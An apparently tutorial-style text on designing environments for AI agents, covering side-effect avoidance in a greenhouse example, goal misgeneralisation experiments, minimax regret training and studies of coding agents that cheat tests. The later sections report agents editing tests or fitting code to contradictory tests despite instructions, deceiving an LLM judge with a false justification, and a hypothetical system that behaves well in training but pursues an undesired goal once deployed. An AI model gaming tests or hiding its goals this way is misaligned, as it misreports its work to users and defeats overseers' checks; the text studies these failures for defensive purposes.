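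Suppose the robot's route crosses four cells of a six-cell rug, and each crossed cell adds a penalty of 5, for a total of 20. In the simulations by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, a protective sheet has a cost of 0.2 per unit of area, and removing the rug has a cost of 0.4 per unit. The designer has to cover or remove the whole rug, not just the four cells the robot crosses.

| Modification | Remaining penalty | Cost | Utility |
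|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Protective sheet | 0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Rug removed | 0 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 17.6 |

The designer chooses the sheet. Both changes eliminate the penalty, so only the cost separates them.

The difference is small enough that a sheet that lets some dirt through could reverse the result. If the remaining penalty is more than 0.3 per crossed cell, the sheet's utility falls below 17.6 and removing the rug becomes the better choice. If the robot crosses only one cell of a 30-cell rug, the sheet costs 6 and prevents a penalty of 5, so the designer should leave the rug as it is. The sheet becomes worthwhile if the robot crosses the room every day, because its cost is spread over all the runs it protects.

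The formula also leaves out what the user loses from the change itself. A plastic sheet, for example, may spoil a rug for someone who bought it to look at. The designer would have to add this loss to the cost.

### What the simulations found

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tried the method on a simulated 15 by 15 grid with 24 possible modifications. The robot's moves succeeded 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot slid to the right. Dirtying the rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. The slack and the tolerance were both zero, so the robot could not lose any time and the designer could not accept any damage.

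The designer needed to see at most five runs to find a policy-preserving change that avoided the side effects. This was true even when every route to the goal originally caused side effects, so better planning by the robot couldn't have helped.

They also tested a version in which the designer considers only three modifications. To choose them, the algorithm finds pairs that lead to similar environments and drops the more expensive modification in each pair. It measures similarity by the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all features in the two environments that appear in only one of them. This version did about as well as the full one, although the designer tried three modifications instead of six after 50 or 100 observed runs.

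With only two runs, the designer tried a single modification in each version. The number of modifications tried probably rises with more runs because they reveal rarer accidents, and a designer with zero tolerance who sees an accident even once has to keep looking for another modification. Suppose a robot passes a vase and hits it only if it slides at one particular step, which happens in one run out of ten. The probability that five runs all miss the accident is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It falls to 12% for 20 runs and about half a percent for 50.

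The main comparison was with human feedback. A simulated person gave up to 500 responses approving or disapproving of the robot's actions, and the robot stopped using the actions that the person rejected. This hardly reduced the side effects, because the robot then picked another action that could be just as bad. For example, if it was not allowed to push the box east onto the rug, it could still push it north onto the rug. In a second version, a classifier learned from the responses to predict which other actions the person would reject. That reduced the side effects, though less than shaping did.

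The conditions favoured shaping. The robot ignores any feedback that would make it exceed its slack, so with zero slack it could only switch to an equally good route. Apart from the robot's own coordinates, it also had no information about where the rug was. The simulated designer had access to the penalties and to a list of changes that included a suitable one.

In the 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues, feedback with generalisation failed on a modified version of the box-pushing task. They attribute the failure to the slack and to features missing from the robot's state. In the article's other experiments, feedback worked well for robots that could represent the relevant features, with up to 7,000 queries. So the result depends heavily on what the robot can perceive. A robot that can tell rug from floor can learn to go around the rug, and the user may prefer that to covering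 the rug with a sheet.

### Potholes

The second simulation concerns self-driving cars on a 25 by 15 grid. Crossing a cell has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passengers a bumpy ride, with a penalty of 2, and driving fast through a deep one may damage the car, with a penalty of 5. The designer, here a road authority, can lower the speed limit in a zone at a cost of 0.5 per pothole there, or fill potholes at a cost of 2 each.

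Filling a pothole is policy-preserving, but lowering the speed limit is not, and it requires slack because the cars take longer. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein varied the slack from 0 to 25% of the original optimum and the tolerance from 0 to 25% of the original penalty. Increasing the slack reduced the side effects more effectively than any other adjustment. The later article reports that the side effects disappeared with a slack of 25%, regardless of the tolerance.

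In that article, Saisubramanian and colleagues also found a disadvantage of a short list. A designer who considered all the modifications could avoid the side effects after seeing ten runs, while a designer limited to four reduced them but never eliminated them. The selection drops changes that lead to similar environments, but similar environments can still differ in a detail that matters, such as a single pothole.

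One repair to a road can benefit every car that uses it. If a modification $\omega$ lowers the penalty of car $i$ by $r_i$, the utility of the modification for $K$ cars is the sum of these reductions minus a single cost:

$$U(\omega) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K - C(E,\omega).$$

Filling a shallow pothole costs 2 and prevents a penalty of 2 per car, so its utility is 0 for one car and 18 for ten.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein sensibly suggest that a lower speed limit may be best for a rarely used road, and filling the potholes for a busy one, but their formula favours the lower limit on both. If $K$ cars pass one deep pothole, lowering the limit has a utility of $5K - 0.5$ and filling the hole has a utility of $5K - 2$. Lowering the limit is therefore better by 1.5, however many cars there are. The slack limits the time that cars lose, but the formula doesn't subtract this loss from the utility.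 If each car loses one unit of time, and this matters as much as one unit of penalty, filling the hole is better for two or more cars.

The simulations used between 10 and 300 cars, each with its own start and destination and a slack of 25%. Feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping when there were few cars, but someone had to supervise each car. With up to 500 responses per car, 300 cars could require 150,000 responses. For 300 cars, shaping took 752 seconds when the designer considered all eight modifications and 491 seconds with only four.

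Those are computing times. The designer's estimates were based on 100 runs for each of the 300 cars, and a person couldn't score 30,000 runs in minutes as a program can. The method also assumes that the cars have the same abilities and the same kind of task, and that each stays within its slack. The car with the least slack can therefore rule out a change that would suit the other 299. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method doesn't account for robots with other tasks, which even a temporary change might hinder.

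### Whether people would do it

Environment shaping requires someone willing to make the changes, such as laying a sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them to a survey about a household robot and a self-driving car. They analysed 180 valid responses for each scenario.

Most people said they would put up with minor side effects. About 77% would tolerate a household robot that, for example, sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. About half said the side effects didn't affect their trust in the system. Another 34% said their trust in the robot might suffer if the problem persisted, and 43% said the same about the car.

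For the household robot, 74.45% of respondents were willing to put a protective sheet on the surface, and 64.39% of these would buy the sheet for $10 if the manufacturer didn't supply it. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, and 62.04% of these would pay $50 for it. Since 92.5% of 180 respondents is 166.5 people, either the percentage or the number of respondents must be slightly off. Of all respondents, about 48% would pay for the sheet and 57% for the sensor.

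The higher figure is weak evidence about environment design, because a sensor that limits a car's speed changes the car, not the road. The sheet is a better test, but people were answering a question about an imaginary robot and didn't have to buy a sheet, lay it or keep it straight. The share who would actually do this is probably lower, perhaps much lower among people who had just said that the side effect didn't bother them.

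### Watching the robot or modelling the user

Sikes and colleagues object that asking people to change the environment themselves takes "extensive human intervention". Their method uses a user model to choose the change, so nobody has to watch the robot or judge its side effects.

The objection is partly convincing. If the designer has 24 modifications to score and tries six before finding a good one, they could need 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 + 20 + 19 = 129 estimates. A list of three reduces the maximum to six, so the short list is more valuable than it appears in the simulations. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people are slow, make mistakes and may lack the skills that some changes require.

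But obtaining the user model also takes work. Both methods also need someone to supply the list of modifications and, usually, a person to carry out the chosen one. The planner-based search removes only the observation and scoring.

The methods also have different aims. Sikes describes avoiding side effects as a by-product of bringing the robot's final state closer to the one the user expects. If the user knows that the robot will push the box over the rug, they expect a dirty rug and get one, so the goal state divergence is zero, although the penalty is still 20. Conversely, if a robot waters the plants with a hose under covered lamps, the final state differs from the user's expectation in two fluents, but nothing is damaged. Shaping would make no changes in that case. The penalty that shaping measures is more relevant to a user who cares more about the rug than about predicting the final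 state correctly.

### Why shaping would not save the greenhouse

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that side effects are undesirable but not safety-critical. This excludes the greenhouse fire, and the assumption cannot simply be dropped.

The method gives the robot's task priority over avoiding side effects. Suppose a colleague has borrowed the pail, and the only modification on the list is to remove the hose. Without the hose, the robot has no way to water the plants, so it returns no runs. The algorithm therefore rejects the change and returns the original environment as the best available. The robot waters the plants and the greenhouse burns down. This order of priorities is reasonable when the side effect is a dirty rug, but the robot should have left the plants dry to avoid a fire.

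A designer who relies on observed behaviour can also miss rare accidents. If the hose causes a fire in one watering out of a thousand, someone who watches 100 waterings has about a 90% chance of seeing no fires.

How the designer learns of the damage matters too. If the robot's sample runs are plotted on a map rather than carried out, a designer who reads "take hose, spray plants" and remembers the hot lamps can still prevent the damage. But if the designer can recognise the damage only by seeing it, it has to happen once, which is acceptable when the damage is just dirt.

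A designer could use the planner-based search, or a simple lock on the cupboard, for the dangers that someone can name in advance, and rely on watching the robot for the rugs and vases that nobody thought to include in a model.

### Later uses of the same loop

Saisubramanian and colleagues planned to develop ways to find useful modifications automatically and to switch between feedback and shaping. They assumed the designer would be a person but noted that it could be any autonomous agent. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 automates the choice of modifications, but for other purposes.

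*Learn to Change the World* (2025) belongs to research on configurable Markov decision processes, in which the agent can choose the configuration of its environment as well as its policy, and makes both choices to raise its own reward. This requires no human effort, but it also leaves out the human's interests. A box-pushing robot of this kind would clear obstacles from its path but would never cover the rug, because a dirty rug doesn't lower its reward.

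In *EnvHarness* (2026), the designer is itself an AI agent. It reads another agent's runs and then changes the environment. It can use code to alter the agent's actions, the environment's responses or what the agent observes, or it can use a series of actions to set up a new starting state. The loop is much like the one with the rug, except that the aim is to give the agent useful training. The designer is therefore told to treat changes to commands the agent never uses as irrelevant, whereas in shaping, the changes that the robot's policy ignores are often the best ones.

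## Designing environments for agents that learn

So far the robot's goal has been fixed, and a good design ensured that any way of reaching it also gave the user what they intended. But a robot that learns from rewards needs to train in situations where it can reach a similar goal without reaching the intended one. Otherwise, pursuing either goal earns the same reward, and the robot may learn the wrong one.

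Suppose a greenhouse robot learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 each time it waters the plants without starting a fire. During training, the pail always hangs on a hook by the door. The robot may learn to use the pail, or it may learn to use whatever hangs on the hook. Both habits earn the full reward every time, so more training of the same kind won't correct the wrong one. If someone later hangs the hose on the hook, a robot with the wrong habit will use the hose.

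The designer could have prevented this by hanging other things on the pail's hook during training, including the hose, preferably in a simulator, where fires do no damage. Once the robot is at work, the designer should follow the earlier advice again and keep the hose away from that hook. Even a robot with the wrong habit does no harm as long as the pail stays there.

### The coin at the end of the level

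*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar failure in which the agent can no longer act competently. A competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse states than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

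Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trains alongside an expert that does so. The agent learns to follow the expert. When the researchers substitute an expert that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still follows, although it can observe that it is losing reward. In the hose story, by contrast, the request was incomplete, and the robot satisfied it perfectly.

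It isn't always obvious whether an agent has the wrong goal or no goal at all, so Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the agent did in the new environment. They compare $p_{agt}(\tau)$, the average probability of that behaviour among agents that pursue some goal, with $p_{dev}(\tau)$, its average probability among policies that react to what they observe without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward and

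$$p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau).$$

On a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so for their main experiments the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and collects a single coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the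 end of the level.

The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything except the feature that mattered, since running to the right always led to the coin.

To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, so its goal was to move right, not to reach the wall. But the agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a different goal from the one the agent acted on, and both were wrong.

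Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in between 0% and 20% of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. An agent that can't see the coin still sometimes bumps into it, so they also worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

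Small changes to the coin's position can be enough to teach an agent to seek the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent found coins throughout the level. The same approach worked less well in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner. They gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

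Varying an object's position also doesn't help when the ambiguity is about another feature. In another maze, the mouse learned to find a yellow line that could be anywhere. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, so a designer who wanted it to find lines would have had to include some red ones.

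*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different approach, in which the agent keeps learning in levels where the coin has moved but gets no reward information there. This approach still requires someone to supply those levels.

### Finding the levels that matter

A designer who suspects that the agent is running to the wall rather than the coin can move the coin. But designers usually don't know in advance which wrong goal an agent will learn, and the levels that would reveal it may be rare.

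Suppose a mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 less than a perfect mouse, so training that maximises average reward provides little incentive to correct it.

The loss is easier to see level by level. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the gap between the best expected return in that level and the return that $\pi$ gets:

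$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The return $V$ is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, though the mouse example ignores that. For the mouse that runs to the corner, there are three kinds of level:

| Level | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
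| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that picks training levels with high regret will pick those where the cheese is away from its usual place, because the mouse gets none of the available return there. If the program picks half the training levels, the mouse's average return falls from 0.99 to about 0.5. A program that picked levels with low returns instead would be just as likely to choose those where the cheese is walled off, from which the mouse learns nothing.

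Dennis, Jaques and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). In *unsupervised environment design*, the developer specifies what can vary, such as the position of the walls, and a program generates levels within those limits. In their version, called PAIRED, the program looks for levels where one agent, the antagonist, does well and another, the protagonist, does badly. The difference between their scores estimates the protagonist's regret. An unsolvable level gives a difference of zero, so the program earns no reward for generating it.

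Dennis and colleagues wanted agents that could cope with unfamiliar levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether the same kind of training also gives agents the right goal.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than some amount $C$ of the return it should be earning. In the other training levels, such an agent loses nothing. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment. Because training rarely finds the best policy, the researchers assume it may end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

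They first show that maximising the average return is risky. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment.

In the mouse example, let $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment levels. The mouse that runs to the corner loses 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

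*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst possible mix of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return at work, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has no regret in any level. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level and in any mix of levels. The corner-running mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, so the result doesn't apply to it.

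If the mouse can't see where the cheese is, even the best policy will have some regret, and the guarantee weakens. It also covers only the levels that the program can generate, so a mouse trained in mazes could still behave unexpectedly in a garden.

### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of computer-generated maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which agents given ordinary training on random levels began to pursue the intended goal.

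| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

So the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is not a general rule.

They compared this with two methods that select levels by regret. One trains the agent on a stock of levels in which it has done much worse than it could have. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

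But an exact calculation requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers could compute this for their mazes, but that isn't possible for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This failed in Keys and Chests, where each chest needs a key and only opening chests earns a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

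Suppose the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a distinguishing level. The program then treats one chest as the best possible result, estimates the regret as zero and discards the level, although the agent could have opened two more. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

Selecting levels also can't help if none of them distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. ACCEL still worked in that case when its random changes could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict which wrong goal the agent might learn, but does have to let the program vary whatever would reveal it.

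### When the reward leaves out the fire

All of this assumes that the reward is right in the levels the program selects, which isn't true of the original greenhouse request. If the robot earns 1 for watered plants and nothing else affects the reward, using the hose earns the maximum that any policy can. Its regret is therefore zero, and the program would not favor a level in which the greenhouse burns down.

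Designers can use regret to detect that a robot has learned the wrong goal from the right reward, but they still need a user model or someone who watches the robot to detect that the user forgot to mention something, such as fire.

Agents that understand their situation also pose a difficulty. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal but knows its designers would penalise it for pursuing that goal. During training, it would behave as they intended, so its regret would be low in every level. If it met the same levels in deployment, it would have to behave well there too. But it might recognise deployment by some feature that the program never reproduced in training, and then pursue the undesired goal.

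### Coding agents and the tests that score them

Language models can misgeneralise too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?". Every example had involved a question, so none showed that Gopher could answer without asking one.

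Language models that write software are a more consequential case. The user describes what a program should do and often supplies tests, which are short pieces of code that check the result. A program that does what the user described will normally pass the tests, but a program that doesn't may pass them too, so passing doesn't show whether the agent did the job.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two much as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the description. The researchers told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong.

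GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. In another version, which kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. The agents generally either edited the tests or wrote code that fitted the tests without doing what the user had described. All the models date from 2025, so these percentages may not hold for their successors.

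In these experiments, the agents could read and change the tests. Zhong and colleagues then restricted this access on the SWE-bench tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks, probably because tests contain details that the description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message.

When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the original tasks recovered. This restriction worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests. It helped less with GPT-5 and o3, because they also cheated in other ways.

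The researchers tried two other changes to the agents' working conditions, and the next table compares all four. The single-attempt figures are averages over all the models, and the cheating rates are for the version with contradictory tests.

| Change | Cheating on altered tasks | Performance on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests hidden | Almost none | Lower |
| Tests read-only | No edited tests, but other methods remain | Recovers |
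| One attempt instead of several | 38% → 33% | 83% → 80% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% | Slightly lower |

Hiding the tests, like removing the hose, takes away something useful to the agent along with the opportunity to misuse it. The true loss in performance may be smaller than it looks, however, because some of the lost performance may have come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues checked some of the suspicious solutions to the original tasks and found that most of them also relied on cheating.

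A designer can also improve an environment by adding something, such as the option to hand over the task. Before this option was added, the instructions told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the system reported each failed submission and asked them to continue. The option let an agent end the task immediately by submitting a set phrase. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so a designer using several models might want to combine it with read-only tests.

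How much this matters depends on how often real tests are wrong. If 5% of tasks have a faulty test and an agent cheats on 54% of those, it will submit a wrong program that passes the test on 2.7% of all tasks. At a cheating rate of 9%, that falls to 0.45%.

Stricter instructions also had a large effect, though they aren't a change to the environment. On LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions only reduced its cheating rate from 66% to 54%.

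### Repairing environments before training

An exploitable test does more damage in training than in deployment. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and a program that passes by cheating gets the same reward as one that does the job. Its regret is zero, as it was for the robot with the hose, so selecting levels by regret won't expose the cheating, and someone has to repair the tests.

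The consequences of leaving exploits in an environment seem to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat from rewards unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models trained on examples of cheating generalized the cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen models did.

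Faulty tests also need repair, even if they are hard to exploit. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists tests that reject correct solutions among the reasons for dropping that benchmark. An agent that trains on a task with such a test gets no reward for a correct program and can succeed only by fitting its code to the mistake, as in the tasks that ImpossibleBench deliberately makes impossible.

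In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made a coding environment easy to exploit and found that keeping some tests hidden hardly improved detection of programs that only fit the visible ones. A language model that read and judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases.

But their problems came from LiveCodeBench, and larger projects seem harder to judge. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent claimed its program was necessary for compatibility with older software, and the judge accepted the claim although it contradicted the task. If developers withheld the reward whenever such a judge objected, 35–58% of the cheating on SWE-bench would still earn the reward.

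Other parts of the environment may need repair as well as the tests. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, points out in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a project's version history can reveal the solution. NIST, the US standards institute, found that o3 had looked up newer code online in two of 498 tasks. Poolside recommends more precise task descriptions, measures of success beyond the pass rate, and regular reviews of what the agents did.

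## Checking the changed environment before relying on it

A change to a greenhouse can have drawbacks, just as hiding the tests made coding agents solve fewer tasks, so a designer should check the changed greenhouse before relying on it. The checks that need only a planner come first because they take minutes and don't require running any water.

### The robot's other tasks

The designer starts by running the planner on every task the robot has to do in the changed environment. A design fails if some task no longer has a plan, or if the best remaining plan is worse than the slack allows. Suppose the greenhouse robot also needs the hose to wash the floor. Removing the hose passes the check for watering but fails it for washing the floor, which the designer would miss by checking only watering.

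The limit on divergence should apply to the highest upper bound across the tasks rather than the average, although Sikes and colleagues allow either. If three tasks have upper bounds of 0, 0 and 5, the average is about 1.7. This passes a limit of 2, even though the robot can still burn down the greenhouse in one of the tasks.

A planner may find no plan because none exists or because it ran out of time. In the check on tasks, finding no plan means that the design fails. But to test for an upper bound of 0, Sikes had the planner look for a pair of plans that end in different states, so finding none means that the design passes. The designer should therefore confirm that the search finished, and count a time-out as a failure in both checks.

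Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that slack is hard to verify if the robot plans only approximately. For example, the hose plan costs 2 in the original greenhouse and the pail plan costs 4. If the robot's planner fails to find the hose plan, it computes a cost of 4 both before and after the designer removes the hose, so the loss appears to be 0 when it is 2.

### Damage done by the change itself

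Goal state divergence does not reveal the side effects of a modification, because Sikes and colleagues apply each modification to both the user model and the robot model. If plastic covers melt onto the hot lamps, they melt in both models, so the melted plastic adds nothing to the divergence.

The designer has to compare the changed greenhouse with the original one instead. An easy way is to make the change, leave the robot switched off for a day and see what happens. Any melted plastic is then caused by the covers rather than the robot. The design also has a problem if the gardener has trouble finding the hose.

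Several robots can also get in each other's way after a change. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that a modification creates no new coordination problem, and add that any effect on coordination would show up as a loss beyond the slack. But the loss shows up only if each robot's plan accounts for the others. Suppose two robots share a pail and a hose, and the designer removes the hose. If each robot plans as though it were alone, both plans cost 4 and seem acceptable. The queue for the pail forms only when the robots work at the same time, so the designer needs to run them together.

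### When the user model is wrong

The designer can test how much the design depends on the user model by changing one fact in the model at a time and recalculating the upper bound. If changing a fact pushes the bound over the limit, the design relies heavily on that fact being correct.

This is practical for problems of the size Sikes tested. Her largest had 95 fluents, and one upper-bound test on it took about 1.5 seconds. At that speed, testing a change to each fluent of the initial state in turn takes less than two and a half minutes, and testing changes to every pair takes just under two hours. Mistakes about what the robot can do, rather than what is in the room, need separate tests.

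In the greenhouse without a hose, the upper bound is 0 for a user who expects the pail. But if nobody has told the experienced gardener that the hose is gone, the gardener expects a used hose and wet lamps, so the upper bound is 3. Nothing burns, however, because the user model doesn't affect which state the robot reaches.

A more direct check is to list the final states the robot can reach and show them to the actual user. Without the hose, there is only one, in which the robot has watered the plants using the pail. The user can approve it in a few seconds, so errors in the user model hardly matter. With covered lamps, there are three states to approve, which is still manageable. A warehouse might have thousands, and the designer would have to pick out the worst ones to show.

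### What nobody put on the list

The user can approve only what the list describes. Once the hose is gone, the robot may carry a full pail up and down the aisle and spill a little on every trip. If neither model has a fluent for a slippery floor, the design will pass every calculation even though the gardener could slip and fall.

Only a trial run will reveal this. The lamps should be off and cold so that a stray splash doesn't start a fire. It also helps if the person who inspects the greenhouse afterward has never seen the list of fluents, since whoever wrote it will tend to look for the things on it.

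The choice of sample runs also matters. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that a designer can reconstruct the robot's whole policy only if the runs include every state the policy can lead to. Watching the same ordinary morning twenty times won't cover all those states, so the designer should start some runs with the pail on the wrong shelf or with somebody standing in the aisle.

Because trials can miss rare accidents, the number of runs matters too. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the designer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 successful runs, or more than eight years of daily watering. A simulator is faster, but it can only produce the accidents that someone has programmed into it.

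### Discouraging and preventing

A robot may also choose its plans differently than the designer assumed. This matters little if the designer has removed the hose, but a lot if the designer has only moved it.

Suppose the robot chooses its plans in the way that Sikes's noisily rational user does. If it has one pail plan and one hose plan, and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, then

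$$P(\text{hose}) = \frac{e^{-c_{\text{hose}}}}{e^{-c_{\text{pail}}}+e^{-c_{\text{hose}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_{\text{hose}}-c_{\text{pail}}}}.$$

The pail plan costs 4. If the designer moves the hose so that the hose plan costs 6, the robot uses the hose in $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%, of runs. If the hose plan costs 14, the share falls to about 0.005%. If the designer removes the hose, the share is zero.

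If the robot waters daily, a 12% chance each time gives a 59% chance that it uses the hose in the first week. With a cost of 14, the chance is only 1.6% per year for one greenhouse, but a company with 100 such greenhouses should still expect one or two fires a year.

All of this depends on the assumed choice rule, as the next table shows.

| How the robot chooses | Hose plan costs 6 | Hose plan costs 14 | Hose removed |
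|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$ | 12% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}/2}$ | 27% | 0.7% | 0% |
| At random among plans that cost at most 2 more than the cheapest | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| The cheapest plan in 99% of runs, either plan at random in the rest | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

As the last row shows, carrying the hose farther away achieves nothing if the robot's mistakes are unrelated to cost, perhaps because it sometimes misreads its map. Many planners also aren't random. Given the same greenhouse, they return the same plan every time, so the true rate is either 0% or 100%, and the 12% only reflects the designer's uncertainty about which it is.

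Even under the exponential rule, the result depends on how many plans there are. If the robot can fetch the hose by ten routes that each cost 6, and there is still only one pail plan, it uses the hose more than half the time.

The pail's location matters as much as the hose's, because the rule depends on the difference between the two plans' costs. If someone leaves the pail at the far end of the greenhouse, raising the pail plan's cost to 10, a robot whose hose plan costs 6 uses the hose 98% of the time. If the hose plan costs 14, the robot uses the hose 1.8% of the time, about 400 times as often as before the pail was moved.

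Whether discouragement is good enough depends on the damage. If a fire again does damage equivalent to 100 hours of work, a hose plan at 6 causes an expected loss of about 12 hours per watering under the exponential rule. At 14, the expected loss is 16 seconds. But removing the hose takes 10 minutes once, so it still saves time overall after 37 waterings if nobody else needs the hose. Discouragement is fine for a misplaced pail, but for a danger like fire, a designer should insist on an acceptable upper bound over all plans, because that bound doesn't depend on a choice rule.

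### After an update

The zeros in the last column are also correct only if the robot model lists everything the robot can do. Suppose an update lets the robot water distant beds by throwing water from the pail. It can now splash a bare lamp without a hose. If it does, the final state differs from the expected one in three fluents (the lamp is wet, the lamp is broken and there is a fire), so the upper bound rises from 0 to 3 and the unchanged design no longer works.

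New actions can only add plans to the robot model, so they can never lower the upper bound or raise the lower bound. A design that passed the upper-bound check before such an update may therefore fail it afterward, while a design that failed before will still fail. If an update removes actions, the upper bound cannot rise, but the robot may lose its only plan for some task. An update that changes what an existing action does can raise the upper bound or leave a task without a plan. The bounds over optimal plans are less predictable, because one new action can allow a better plan that replaces all the previously optimal ones.

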